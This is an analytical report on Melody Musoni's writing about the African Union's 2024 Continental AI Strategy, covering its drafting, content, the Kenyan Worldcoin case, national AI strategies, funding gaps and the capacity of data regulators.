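# Melody Musoni on the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

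## The African Union's AI strategy and Melody Musoni's work on it

Melody Musoni is a lawyer and policy analyst who writes about how African governments should govern artificial intelligence (AI) and the data it depends on. Much of that work concerns the Continental AI Strategy, a framework for 2025 to 2030. The African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states, endorsed the strategy in July 2024. Six months before the endorsement, Musoni set out what such a strategy should contain, and has since written about what African states and their partners must do to implement it.

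Musoni came to AI from data protection. *Melody Musoni*, a staff biography published by Musoni's employer, ECDPM, lists a doctorate in cybercrime and cloud computing law, two law degrees from the University of the Witwatersrand, and a post as data protection adviser at the secretariat of the Southern African Development Community. An undated interview by Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, also titled *Melody Musoni*, adds more than a decade in legal practice and an advisory role on a project about AI in African primary schools. Reflecting this background, Musoni tends to treat AI rules as an extension of data rules and asks early on who will enforce them.

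ECDPM, the European Centre for Development Policy Management, is a Dutch non-profit foundation and think tank on relations between Europe and Africa, with about 70 experts and offices in Maastricht and Brussels. Its core funder is the Dutch government. ECDPM says in *Funding* that its mix of money leaves it free to set its own, non-partisan agenda. Its funding overview for 2025 totals €8.6 million. The Dutch foreign ministry gave just under €3 million of that, about 35%. A dozen budget lines under the European Commission's name add up to roughly €1.05 million, the largest from its digital transformation unit. The AU's own development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, paid €187,000 for short-term projects. Musoni therefore writes about an AU strategy, and the EU's part in it, from an institute that both sides fund. This is relevant when Musoni discusses European funding and joint rules, though it is not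 evidence of a slant, and Musoni's ECDPM papers carry a note that the views are the author's own.

### What the AU can ask of its members

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is not binding. It contains goals and recommended steps, and each government decides whether to turn them into a national AI strategy, a budget or a law. The AU calls this "domesticating" the strategy, and the document leaves "the ultimate and critical responsibility" for it with member states. The AU Commission, the organisation's permanent secretariat, can advise, train officials, convene meetings and look for money, but the strategy gives it no power to penalise a government that doesn't domesticate the strategy.

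The Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cyber security and personal data protection, binds the states that ratify it. AU leaders adopted it in 2014, but it entered into force only on 8 June 2023. In the Oxford interview, Musoni said 15 states had ratified it. The convention matters for AI because it covers the automated processing of personal data, as Musoni noted in 2023 in ECDPM's *Looking into the crystal ball*. But Musoni also argued there that it will have little effect on AI in countries that have no data protection law of their own, or no regulator independent enough to enforce one.

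Like the strategy, the AU Data Policy Framework of 2022 is guidance. It covers how states should manage, protect and share data, and the African Union presents it as a step towards a single digital market in which data flows across African borders. Musoni reads it as supporting digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the data, infrastructure and rules its digital economy depends on, while warning against laws that force companies to store data locally.

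The AI strategy has few data rules of its own and relies on the convention and the framework. The AU proposes a further regional instrument, in line with both, on data sharing and cross-border transfers for AI. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Future of Privacy Forum analysts Akana and King'ori therefore expect data protection and data governance laws to play a key part in African AI regulation.

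The AU usually works through soft instruments in this field. The Bennett School (2025), at the University of Cambridge, reviewed 99 AU documents and found that most were broader digital policies or communiqués. It interpreted this as a sign of non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination on AI.

### How the strategy came about

The strategy's history includes overlapping drafts. The idea goes back to 2019, when the AU's committee of communications ministers, meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, asked for a working group to study a common African stance on AI. AUDA-NEPAD and its panel of experts on emerging technologies did the first real drafting. They gathered AI specialists in Kigali from 27 February to 3 March 2023 to finish a draft, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence is at the core of discussions in Rwanda* (2023). They evidently did not finish it, because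 a "finalisation" workshop followed in Addis Ababa from 7 to 11 August, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence Experts envision a transformative future for Africa* (2023).

AUDA-NEPAD's white paper *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa*, dated June 2023, came between the two workshops. Its opening pages refer to it as "This Continental Strategy", but IDRC, the Canadian funder that supported it, describes it in *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence* as a call for a continental strategy, which seems more accurate.

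The Commission then began writing the strategy. In November 2023 the ministers' committee approved a conceptual framework setting out the strategy's key elements. The Executive Council, the AU's council of ministers, endorsed the framework and told the Commission to speed up work on the full text. In April 2024 the Commission held online consultations on AI's benefits, its risks and ethics, African capabilities, and cooperation. The African Union (2024) opened them to all stakeholders. That same month AUDA-NEPAD was still presenting its panel's drafting work to a Washington audience. CSIS's *The African Union AI Continental Strategy* (2024), which advertised the event, listed the work as due for completion by July.

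It is hard to tell how much of the 2023 draft survived. The Commission left the Kigali and Addis Ababa workshops out of the history it printed in the final strategy, although it thanked AUDA-NEPAD staff among the contributors. *Envisioning Africa's AI governance landscape in 2024* (Musoni, 2024), Musoni's main paper on the subject, dates from that January and refers to the unpublished 2023 draft, which Musoni expected the AU summit to endorse in February.

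The Commission had a draft ready for validation in May. In the acknowledgements of the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), it credited UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, with technical and financial support; the final version mentions only technical support. Communications ministers unanimously endorsed the strategy and a separate digital compact on 13 June, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The Executive Council approved the strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024, about ten weeks after the validation draft.

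### What the strategy contains

The executive summary lists five focus areas: harnessing the benefits of AI, addressing its risks, building capabilities, fostering regional and international cooperation, and stimulating investment. A later list has six because it includes governance and regulation as a separate area. The focus areas are divided into fifteen action areas, which the table groups by the chapters in which the AU discusses them.

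| Chapter | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Governance | 1. AI governance and regulation, regional and national |
| Benefits | 2. AI in the public sector; 3. AI in priority sectors; 4. AI in private companies; 5. start-ups |
| Capabilities | 6. Datasets and computing; 7. information integrity and media literacy; 8. skills and talent; 9. research and innovation |
| Risks | 10. Ethical principles; 11. technical standards for safety and security |
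| Investment | 12. Public and private investment |
| Cooperation | 13. Cooperation within Africa; 14. a part in global AI governance; 15. partnerships with other regions |

The timetable has two phases, with a mid-term review between them in 2027. Phase one, in 2025 and 2026, is for preparation: governance frameworks, national AI strategies, fundraising, training, toolkits, an advisory board and centres of excellence. The "core projects" start only in phase two, in 2028, which leaves at most three years before the strategy's period ends.

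The Commission is to do much of the early work. Its tasks are to write a five-year implementation plan that allows for the large differences between member states, commission African-led research on the risks of AI, host a yearly conference on AI safety and security, set up an expert group on peace and security, and find new ways to fund this work. By April 2025, the AU was describing its support for governments as part of a five-year implementation plan, according to the Ethiopian News Agency's *African Union Champions AI for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation*.

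Member states are to write national AI strategies, declare AI a national priority, train and keep specialists, support start-ups and develop rules that can adapt as the technology changes. The AU asks companies to invest and help build datasets and computing capacity. It also asks development partners (foreign governments and international agencies) to support AI that serves Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan, and to help pay for data, computing and skills.

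The strategy has no budget figure. The AU wants AI development to rely mainly on African governments and companies, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities", but in the same chapter it calls finance from the African private sector insignificant. To address this shortfall, it proposes a financing strategy, a regional fund combining development, private and philanthropic money, and two forums on financing between 2025 and 2030. It does not give an amount or name a contributor for any of these.

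Monitoring depends heavily on governments reporting on themselves. Member states are to evaluate their own national strategies, including budgets and targets, while the AU builds an African AI readiness index and a public dashboard. The 2027 review is supposed to judge the first phase and improve the work, but it is also meant to refine the indicators, which is an odd order of events.

### Development and risk in the text

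The AU describes its approach as development-oriented, which in practice means prioritising agriculture, health and education, followed by adaptation to climate change. It chose agriculture on the grounds that African economies are agrarian, and health and education because of Agenda 2063 and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The intended uses are diagnosing crop disease, predicting prices for farm produce, reading medical images, tutoring pupils, and warning people of floods and drought. On climate, the AU cites a UN estimate that weather and water hazards directly affected more than 110 million Africans in 2022 and caused over $8.5 billion in damage.

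The AU's plans for these sectors are modest compared with the problems. In each sector, it plans to designate a centre of excellence, collect examples of AI in use and raise awareness, along with a few more concrete measures such as early warning systems. It sets no targets for how many farms, clinics or schools should be using AI by 2030. The economic case is also loose, and the AU admits that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking. One of its headline figures, $110 to $220 billion, simply assumes that Africa captures 5% of the $2.2 to $4.4 trillion a year that McKinsey estimates generative AI could add to the world economy.

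The strategy is more explicit about the obstacles. By 2023, 40% of Africans used the internet, double the share in 2015, but the AU still considers this too low to support AI development. The continent had 1.8% of the world's large data centres, enough to serve about a tenth of African demand, and power cuts are common in most countries. Two years later, the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, similarly argued in *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* (2026) that the governance ambitions will stay aspirational without massive investment in power, connectivity and computing.

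The AU lists many harms beyond the usual worries about biased systems and privacy. AI may eliminate jobs, widen the gap between men and women, and infringe intellectual property. Data centres use electricity and fresh water in places that are short of both, and discarded equipment adds to electronic waste. The AU also has a category it calls risks to African values, which includes disinformation and hate speech, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign technology that undermines national sovereignty, and AI systems that appropriate or misrepresent indigenous knowledge. Elsewhere the AU adds military risks, including autonomous weapons and systems that help to start a conflict by wrongly predicting one.

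Under the governance plan, governments should start with existing law. They should enact and enforce statutes in areas such as data protection, consumer protection, competition and cybersecurity, and see whether amendments would cover harms from AI. They should then look for gaps. The AU's examples are protections for gig workers, standards for public purchasing of AI, and approval of AI as a medical device. The plan also includes national strategies, impact assessments and continuing research. The AU favours risk-based regulation, in which riskier uses carry heavier duties, and regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test a product under supervision.

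The strategy also proposes that each country have an independent body to oversee AI, enforce standards and offer redress to people whose rights an AI system violates. Public registers would list the AI systems in use and any incidents they cause. The boldest proposal is a regional ethics board that would review applications from research groups planning large new AI systems with significant effects on African societies. The strategy does not say what would oblige these groups to apply, particularly those outside Africa. Because it is not binding, national laws or a treaty would have to require them to do so.

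### Musoni's texts on the subject

The writings that bear most directly on the strategy are these:

- **2023:** *Looking into the crystal ball*, an ECDPM commentary on whether African countries should regulate AI straight away.
- **January 2024:** *Envisioning Africa's AI governance landscape in 2024*, a briefing note by Musoni alone, and the fullest account of what the strategy ought to contain.
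- **October 2024:** a discussion paper by Musoni, Karkare and Teevan (2024), in *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, on why national agendas pull away from continental data policy.
- **After the AU–EU summit of November 2025:** a commentary by Musoni and Mabika, in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*.

Two undated conversations supplement them. The Oxford interview is mainly about digital sovereignty. In ECDPM's podcast *AI in Africa*, Musoni discusses practical uses of AI and the infrastructure, skills and data governance they require.

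## What Musoni asked of the strategy before it was adopted

In the 2023 ECDPM commentary *Looking into the crystal ball*, Musoni asked whether African countries should pass AI laws straight away or wait until they knew more. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and Kenya had just suspended Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency in return for a scan of their eyes. Musoni recommended that governments hold off on AI-specific laws and first strengthen and enforce their data protection laws, or pass them where they had none. Musoni counted 18 African countries without a data protection law in 2023, and 15 in the briefing note of January 2024.

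### Data protection before AI law

Data protection law governs how organisations may collect and use information about identifiable people. Musoni pointed out that it already applies to biometric data, profiling tools and automated processing. It limits such processing and gives individuals rights against it. Many AI systems use this kind of information, so a country with a working data protection law can act against some of the harms of AI before its parliament has agreed on a definition of AI.

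Musoni also wanted data regulators with "teeth" to enforce the law, and gave Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner and South Africa's Information Regulator as examples. Regulators need financial, institutional and political independence, because otherwise governments and companies can pressure them. Musoni argued in the ECDPM commentary that if fines are trivial, a foreign company will see little risk in testing its products on Africans without following local law. Musoni also wanted regulators to use their continental network to draft model rules for particular technologies, such as facial recognition. National governments could then consider these rules, which would already be a form of AI regulation.

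The last step is the regulatory sandbox. Musoni worried that early AI laws could stifle innovation and that governments did not yet understand what they would be regulating. Testing systems in a sandbox against existing rules would show regulators where those rules fall short. Governments could then use the results, together with studies of AI's effects on Africans, to write later AI laws that reflect African values and fit international standards, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

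In the meantime, Musoni urged governments to use the appeal of Africa's market, which has the world's youngest population, to bargain with technology companies. A company seeking access should have to work with small local firms or invest in local AI hubs. If it wants biometric data for identity services, governments could build digital ID systems with private partners under national law. This last proposal is a little at odds with the commentary's treatment of the Worldcoin affair as a case of exploitation.

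### Worldcoin in Kenya

Most of the Worldcoin case happened after Musoni wrote about it, so it is a fair test of the argument. The project's operators scanned people's irises and faces with a device called the Orb and paid them in tokens worth about $49. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from a research centre at Kenya's Strathmore University, dates the first data collection to 31 May 2021. More than 350,000 Kenyans, about a quarter of Worldcoin's customers worldwide, signed up within a week of the later public launch.

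Well before that, on 23 June 2022, the regulator had directed the companies to restrict their data processing, and they replied that they would carry on, according to the High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). In April 2023 the regulator nonetheless registered one of them, Tools for Humanity Corporation, as a data controller, an organisation that decides how to use personal data. It cancelled the registrations that September, after the suspension. In October it found that the companies had broken the Data Protection Act, according to JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023). A parliamentary committee had meanwhile questioned three of the parent company's executives and looked for the legal gaps that had let Worldcoin operate, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five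 Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities*.

On 5 May 2025 the High Court of Kenya ruled that the data collection had violated both the Act and the constitutional right to privacy. The companies had not properly assessed the risks beforehand and had sent data abroad without showing that it would be safe there. The court also found the consent invalid, because people who agree in exchange for tokens, without a clear account of the risks, have not given free and informed consent. It ordered the companies to destroy the data within seven days under the regulator's supervision. The regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice of 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the ruling, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026).

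This is good evidence for the first part of Musoni's argument. Kenya had no AI law, but its 2019 data protection statute was enough to stop an international biometric project and have its data destroyed. In *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty*, Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska (2026) count this among a growing number of cases in which local agencies have used existing laws to assert digital sovereignty against new technology.

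The evidence on "teeth" is weaker. Kenya's regulator was one of Musoni's two models, yet the companies openly defied it in 2022. Five legal and rights organisations, including the Katiba Institute, brought the case that led to the deletion order. They went to court because the Act allows only the people whose data is at stake to complain to the regulator. The regulator told the court that the Act needed amending to keep up with technology. The court's orders included no fine, so the judgment does not test Musoni's claim about deterrent penalties.

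Immaculate Kassait, Kenya's outgoing data commissioner, said in November 2026 that reliance on foreign platforms and limited technical capacity weaken the country's position in negotiations with global technology firms, according to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). In the same article, Kassait recalled that some institutions had responded to the regulator's early approaches by asking "Who are you?" Also in November, a High Court judge set aside a 1.25 million shilling award against a clinic over its security cameras because the clinic had not had a hearing. The judge added that the Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages, according to Rijo (2026), in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*. If other judges agree, the regulator will lose one way of making organisations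 pay for breaches.

### Five requirements and the text of July 2024

Musoni had no published draft to work from when writing the briefing note, so the note mixes forecasts with demands. The phrase "we can expect" often introduces something Musoni plainly thought the strategy should do. Five of these points concern the strategy's content. Musoni did not make the comparison with the adopted text that follows or reach its verdicts.

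Musoni's first requirement was a clear policy on the scarcity of African data. AI systems used in Africa rely heavily on algorithms from elsewhere and have had little African data to train on, so they suit African conditions badly and can reinforce racial and gender bias. The strategy's chapter on datasets and computing contains such a policy. In it, the African Union accepts that AI needs diverse, locally produced data, that most public and private data in Africa is out of reach, and that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans. The AU proposes national data policies, more open government data and regional data pools on subjects such as climate change. Elsewhere, the strategy supports digitising African languages that have few digital resources. It therefore meets Musoni's requirement, but its large weakness is that the AU would only "encourage" access to private data, which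 gives those companies no particular reason to share theirs.

Musoni also asked how the AU would deal with algorithmic bias, and the strategy gives a partial answer. It attributes bias to data from developed countries and development teams that lack diversity, and it calls for legal protection against algorithmic discrimination. It recommends assessing a system's impact on women and vulnerable groups before and after release. It also proposes incentives for citizens who find biases, including prize contests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. But it does not specify who must carry out an assessment or what result would keep a system off the market. On legal protection, the governance chapter proposes only a general review of whether existing laws need amending.

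The strategy does less with ubuntu, which Musoni described as an African value that puts community above individuality. She wanted the strategy to lay out AI principles relevant to Africa. The African Union mentions ubuntu twice, as an example in a list of ethical aims and in a table on Agenda 2063, but not in its eight guiding principles. Under the first of these, "local first", AI should serve African needs and respect cultural values and customs. But the AU doesn't work out how a communal ethic would change the rules. It might mean, for instance, that one person's consent is not enough when a dataset reveals information about a whole village. The AU leaves such questions to future guidelines on AI ethics. Musoni did not work them out either, and gave ubuntu only part of a sentence.

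Two legal scholars, Yilma and Wodajo (2025), are much harsher about this. In *Strategy as Governance*, an editorial for a special section of the journal *Science and Public Policy*, they argue that much of the AU's text follows concepts from Western intergovernmental organisations. They note that the strategy's drafters attended a March 2024 dialogue hosted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which presented the event as a chance to share best practices for the strategy. Nanjala Nyabola, a contributor to the same special section, criticises superficial uses of ubuntu but still thinks the strategy is heading in the right direction, at least in its ethical demand.

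On human rights in general, the strategy goes about as far as a non-binding text can. It commits AI in Africa to all the rights in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But it falls short on mass surveillance, the one example Musoni singled out. The AU names surveillance as a risk in three parts of the strategy but proposes no specific measure against it, such as limits on facial recognition in public places. In two of those parts, its concern is with "unlawful" or "illegal" surveillance, which leaves out whatever a government's own laws permit. The chapter on public services also lists policing and crime prevention among the promising uses of AI and data from connected devices.

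Finally, Musoni wanted a mechanism for the AU to help member states carry out the strategy, so that national policies would fit together. The AU promises to create or strengthen institutions for technical assistance, and to adapt its help to each country's electricity supply, connectivity, skills and laws. It also plans peer learning, readiness assessments and an advisory board. The AU has therefore committed to what Musoni asked for, but it has not yet set up the mechanism, because it did not name the unit that would do the work or give it a budget.

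Some passages in the strategy closely match Musoni's briefing note. Musoni wrote that getting AI investment right could bring "a boom of African AI start-ups and innovation hubs". The strategy's chapter on investment repeats that sentence almost word for word, after another that also closely matches the note. A passage on disinformation is also similar to one in the note. The AU neither cites the note nor lists Musoni among the contributors. The overlap suggests that someone involved in the drafting had read the note, or that both texts borrowed from a common source. It doesn't show that Musoni influenced the AU's position on any of the five points.

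### Should AI laws wait?

The AU partly agrees with Musoni on the order of legislation, since its governance plan also starts with existing law. But the AU doesn't ask governments to hold off on AI laws in the meantime, and it plans to develop model AI legislation that they can adapt.

The AU also differs from Musoni on what a sandbox is for. Musoni's version tests technology against existing rules so that the regulator can learn. The AU strategy's chapter on start-ups describes sandboxes that rely on legislative amendments to permit trials in a limited area or for a limited time, and recommends them as a way to give start-ups access to data. That is closer to an exemption for business. In January 2024 Musoni expected several AI sandboxes to appear across Africa. *Bridging global and local influences* (Onunga, 2026) mentions Kenya's sandbox frameworks, but it cites a 2019 World Bank report,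 which predates the forecast and so is not evidence for it. Both kinds of sandbox also depend on companies accepting supervision, and Worldcoin's operators, who had ignored a direct instruction from the regulator, would probably not have applied.

The best argument against waiting is in an editorial by Yilma and Wodajo, which does not mention Musoni. They write that a strategy is a plan, not legislation, and does not ordinarily create institutions. The EU's 2018 strategy led to the AI Act, but they saw no such transition in Africa by late 2025, when only Morocco and Ethiopia had AI bills under way. They also doubt that governance was the AU's main purpose for its strategy. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, told ministers in July 2024 that the strategy and the digital compact would serve as "advocacy instruments" in UN negotiations. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that unless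 robust governance follows, African policymakers will be "settling for less" than their counterparts elsewhere.

That is milder than saying that Africans are unprotected, but close to it, because nobody can sue a company for breaching a strategy. In one of the articles the editorial introduces, Mulford, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro make the stronger claim about Ethiopia. They find gaps in its national AI policy that leave users of AI and social media at risk of online harms.

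One reply to Musoni's argument is that data protection law is binding. The 2023 commentary recommends that governments enforce statutes and impose serious penalties, not that people rely on strategies while they wait for AI laws. The Worldcoin judgment shows that courts can do a good deal with such a statute. A new AI law would also need an enforcer, and a company that can ignore a regulator's order about personal data might also ignore an order under an AI act.

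This is persuasive where the harm begins with personal data and the country has a law to deal with it. It does not yet help people in the 15 countries that had no such law. It also misses harms that have little to do with personal data. An app that misdiagnoses a crop disease can ruin a farmer's harvest without processing any personal data, and a data regulator would have no obvious reason to get involved. Worldcoin was an easy case for a data regulator because the problem was how the companies collected the data, not what an AI system later did with it.

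Musoni's position had shifted somewhat by January 2024. In the briefing note, Musoni repeated the advice not to rush, but also wrote that governments "must urgently consider" legal frameworks that hold everyone involved in an AI system accountable, from design to use. These should cover foreign companies, even if tracking them down requires help from their home countries. A government probably could not do all of this through data protection law alone.

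The debate has since reached Kenya's AI Bill. *Kenya's AI Bill must encourage innovation, not suffocate it*, an opinion piece in The Standard, recommends building first and regulating as the industry matures, with India as a model. Musoni argued for delay for a different reason, to give regulators time to become stronger and better informed. But a government could easily use Musoni's argument to justify delaying for the industry's sake, because Musoni did not say how strong a regulator must be, or how much a country must have learned from its sandboxes, before it should stop waiting.

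## National strategies, money and skills: the gaps in carrying the strategy out

Musoni's most direct comment on how governments are carrying out the strategy is about schools. Fifteen months after the endorsement, van der Meer, Mare and Musoni (2025) found in *AI in African education* that most countries had yet to write the strategy's education commitments into their plans for secondary schools or vocational training. Under those commitments, primary pupils should learn basic coding, mathematics and critical thinking, secondary schools should add AI, and governments should draw up AI competency frameworks for teachers and students. "Most countries" is a general judgement rather than a count, since they looked closely at only five English-speaking countries (Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa).

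The paper belongs to ECDPM's "AI for social good" project, which covers health, agriculture and education. It followed an interactive tool that Musoni's team built in 2024 to map data policies and data protection laws across the continent (ECDPM, *Mapping AI governance in Africa*). The project's health paper is Apiko and Musoni's *Realising the potential of AI for diagnostics in Africa* (2025). At the project's launch in Brussels on 16 October 2025, Musoni said an "African AI stack", meaning the layers of technology and skills that AI needs, was held back by gaps in infrastructure, data access, connectivity, digital skills, regulation and financing (Limbourg, *AI for social good and Africa's strategic choices*).

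The newest paper, *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni (ECDPM, 25 November 2026), has a wider scope. It maps personal data protection laws, national data strategies, and AI strategies or policy frameworks in every region of Africa. According to its summary, many countries have begun to develop data protection regimes and AI strategies, but progress is uneven, and policy still does too little to address how far AI governance and data governance depend on each other.

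They also trace the outside forces that shape African policy. The European forces include the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules to places where the EU has no authority, and the direct reach of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) beyond EU borders. The other forces are the rivalry between the United States and China and the international summits on AI safety. They call for "simultaneous attention" to data infrastructure, institutional capacity, coordination between countries in the same region, and accountability on ethics.

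The call for "simultaneous" work is in slight tension with Musoni's 2023 advice to fix data protection first and leave AI laws for later. The two are compatible, since a government can hold back an AI bill while it builds data centres and trains officials. But a ministry with little money has to choose, and advice to work on everything at once does not help it much.

In the January 2024 briefing note, Musoni described four gaps: too few national strategies, too little public money, too few experts working for regulators, and training programmes that were too small. The note predates the adopted strategy, although the later ECDPM papers update some of these points.

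### National strategies

Musoni wrote in January 2024 that fewer than ten African countries had a national AI strategy or policy, and named Rwanda, Benin, Egypt, Morocco, Mauritius, Tunisia, Sierra Leone and Senegal. Their goals were similar: more research, better data infrastructure, skills, local products and incentives for investors. Several had help from the same outside organisations, including UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and European development agencies, which may partly explain the similarity.

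Musoni proposed that governments use the AU strategy as a blueprint so that national policies would fit together. Musoni and Mabika still called the strategy a "governance blueprint" after the AU–EU summit of November 2025.

The number of national strategies has clearly risen in a little over two years. A report by Yellow Card, a company that provides infrastructure for digital currencies, put it at 16, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). That is still fewer than a third of the AU's members. Any such count is approximate. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists four "early movers" in its table of adopted strategies: Mauritius (2018), Egypt (2020), and Rwanda and Tunisia (both 2022). Van der Meer and colleagues date Rwanda's policy to 2023, and Musoni's own figure included policies as well as strategies.

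It is much harder to show that governments used the AU text as a blueprint. Apiko and Musoni say that Nigeria's 2024 strategy mirrors the AU's "local first" principle, but Musoni writes in her briefing note that Nigeria had begun drafting in 2023, before the AU had a public text to copy. Ghana's strategy covers a period starting in 2023. Kenya's covers 2025 to 2030, the same years as the AU's, which suggests a link but doesn't establish one.

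The record on data policy gives some reason to doubt that countries will carry out the strategy. In October 2024 Musoni and colleagues found that national agendas did not match the AU's plans for sharing data across borders, citing Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique as examples. Each country faced different problems at home, so a common text could not by itself align their policies. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026) describes the result as a patchwork of rules that could complicate trade within Africa's continental free trade area.

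The AU offers help, but not every country that wants it receives it. Of 35 countries interested in support with the AU Data Policy Framework, 22 were receiving it, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation*. That support concerns data policy, so a government that also wants to adapt the AI strategy needs further help.

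Publishing a strategy is also easier than carrying it out. In *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, Onunwa and Shehu (2025) scored twenty countries on how far they had moved from documents to implementation. Their twelve-point rubric covers institutions, funding, legal and ethical grounding, monitoring and engagement with outside partners. Over half of the twenty had published or drafted a strategy by October 2025, but only a fraction had attached a budget, a law or a monitoring framework to it.

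Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest, but a country can have most of the policy elements in the rubric and still protect people badly. Mulford and colleagues found that Ethiopia's AI policy leaves users exposed to online harms.

Musoni's briefing note had instead predicted that South Africa would "lead the pack" in moving towards a clear national AI strategy, which seemed reasonable at the time. South Africa was setting up an AI institute and ranked second in sub-Saharan Africa, behind Mauritius, on an index of how ready governments were for AI. An upcoming election might also have pushed the ruling party to show results.

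South Africa has taken some of the steps Musoni expected, but it hasn't led. It produced a national AI policy framework in 2024, but Nigeria published a full strategy that year, and Kenya followed with its own. Kenyan senator Karen Nyamu then introduced an AI bill on 19 February 2026. A month later, TechCabal described South Africa as still "in active discussion" about a law.

### Money

Musoni's briefing note identified a few governments that were putting up their own money. Rwanda had a seed fund to invest in AI companies alongside private investors. Egypt planned start-up incubators and incentives for companies to buy AI products locally, while Mauritius offered fiscal incentives to researchers and firms. Musoni thought these packages were too small and most of the money would have to come from international partners and the private sector. The note therefore argued that governments should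 direct programmes such as Global Gateway, the EU's overseas investment scheme, towards the infrastructure they need, and make their countries more attractive to investors.

The diagnosis has held up well. Apiko and Musoni report that most countries have not met an AU commitment to spend 1% of GDP on research and development. In Ecofin Agency's *Africa Risks Becoming a Testing Ground, Not a Builder* (2026), Emmanuel Elolo Agbenonwossi, a consultant who worked on Guinea's national AI strategy, also describes African strategies as underfunded. The AU has the same difficulty with its own plans. It estimated that its 2023–2028 digital education strategy would cost $60 million, but van der Meer and colleagues could not tell from the document which budgets would pay for it.

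Support from partners looks less reliable than it did in January 2024, because some partners have less to give. In the health paper, Apiko and Musoni point to the pause in American aid under the Trump administration and cuts by several European states. African AI start-ups and university researchers rely on grants and prize funds, which people interviewed for the paper considered unsustainable.

Foundations are filling some of the gap. Rwanda opened an AI Scaling Hub in October 2025 with more than $15 million from the Gates Foundation, according to Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80*. Van der Meer and colleagues found that most AI start-ups in African education depend on such philanthropy. They also warn that private developers often put profit first and that foreign governments have geopolitical aims. A government that follows Musoni's advice on funding therefore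 gives up some control over what gets built. The EU funded both this paper and the one on health, and both ask Europe to pay for more AI work in Africa, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

Apiko and Musoni cite an estimate that a complex model for diagnosing cancer costs from $50,000 to develop, which a foundation could easily afford. Data centres are much harder to fund. The continent has just over 100 and needs at least 700 more, by an estimate in the same paper. In the ECDPM podcast, infrastructure comes first among the needs that Musoni and the host discuss. African communications ministers are considering shared regional centres to cut costs, and Cassava Technologies, an African company, has announced an AI data centre using Nvidia's chips. Projects like these probably matter more to the strategy than another round of grants for apps.

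Apiko and Musoni also recommend, as the briefing note did not, that governments check whether an AI tool is worth its price before they spread it through a health system. A study of AI-assisted tuberculosis screening in Malawi found no significant savings over eight weeks, although patients' quality of life improved. Eight weeks is a short time to judge a screening programme, but a finance minister choosing between software and nurses will still want better evidence than a successful pilot.

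Turobov (2025) argues in *Strategic paradox* that the AU uses AI policy to mobilise institutions and assert an African approach before it has the means to sustain one. If that is right, the lack of budgets in 2024 was to be expected, and a fairer test is whether money has followed. Onunwa and Shehu's results suggest that little had by October 2025.

### Regulators

Musoni wanted data protection authorities to do more about AI, but doubted they had the staff. They need people who know AI and data science to assess what a system could do to privacy and other rights. Companies compete for the same people and often pay more. Musoni therefore suggested that regulators pool their resources and hire experts who could work across several countries. Courts would also need training.

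The number of regulators that could share such experts has grown. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026) counted 44 of 54 countries with data protection laws in April 2026, and 37 with a working authority. It found seven countries with no general data protection law, compared with the 15 Musoni counted in January 2024. Yellow Card's figures are slightly higher, at 45 laws and 39 authorities.

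Enforcement has also become tougher. In July 2025 Uganda secured its first criminal conviction under its data law and imprisoned a director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent. Nigeria's regulator fined MultiChoice, a pay-television company, about $500,000 for "patently intrusive" privacy violations. WeeTracker reports both cases as signs of a new phase. They support Musoni's argument that existing law can be enforced, but both involve ordinary misuse of data, so they are weak evidence of whether a regulator could examine an AI system.

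Kenya has one of the stronger data authorities, but its outgoing data commissioner still described limited technical capacity as a weakness in November 2026. Apiko and Musoni add that many of the relevant laws are out of date and barely cover who is accountable for an AI system, who else may see health data, or what happens when a hospital stores it with a foreign cloud company. They cite a 2023 analysis of medical device laws in 12 African countries, which found that none mentioned AI or algorithms in its definition of a device. An expert on loan could explain to a regulator how a diagnostic tool fails, but the regulator would still lack any powers missing from the law.

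Sharing experts still seems sensible, partly because it is cheap. But Musoni did not say who would employ them, who would pay, or how they would deal with laws that differ between countries. A regional economic community (a bloc of neighbouring states, such as the East African Community) would be an obvious host. The briefing note recommends that these blocs help countries pass data protection laws, but not that they host shared experts.

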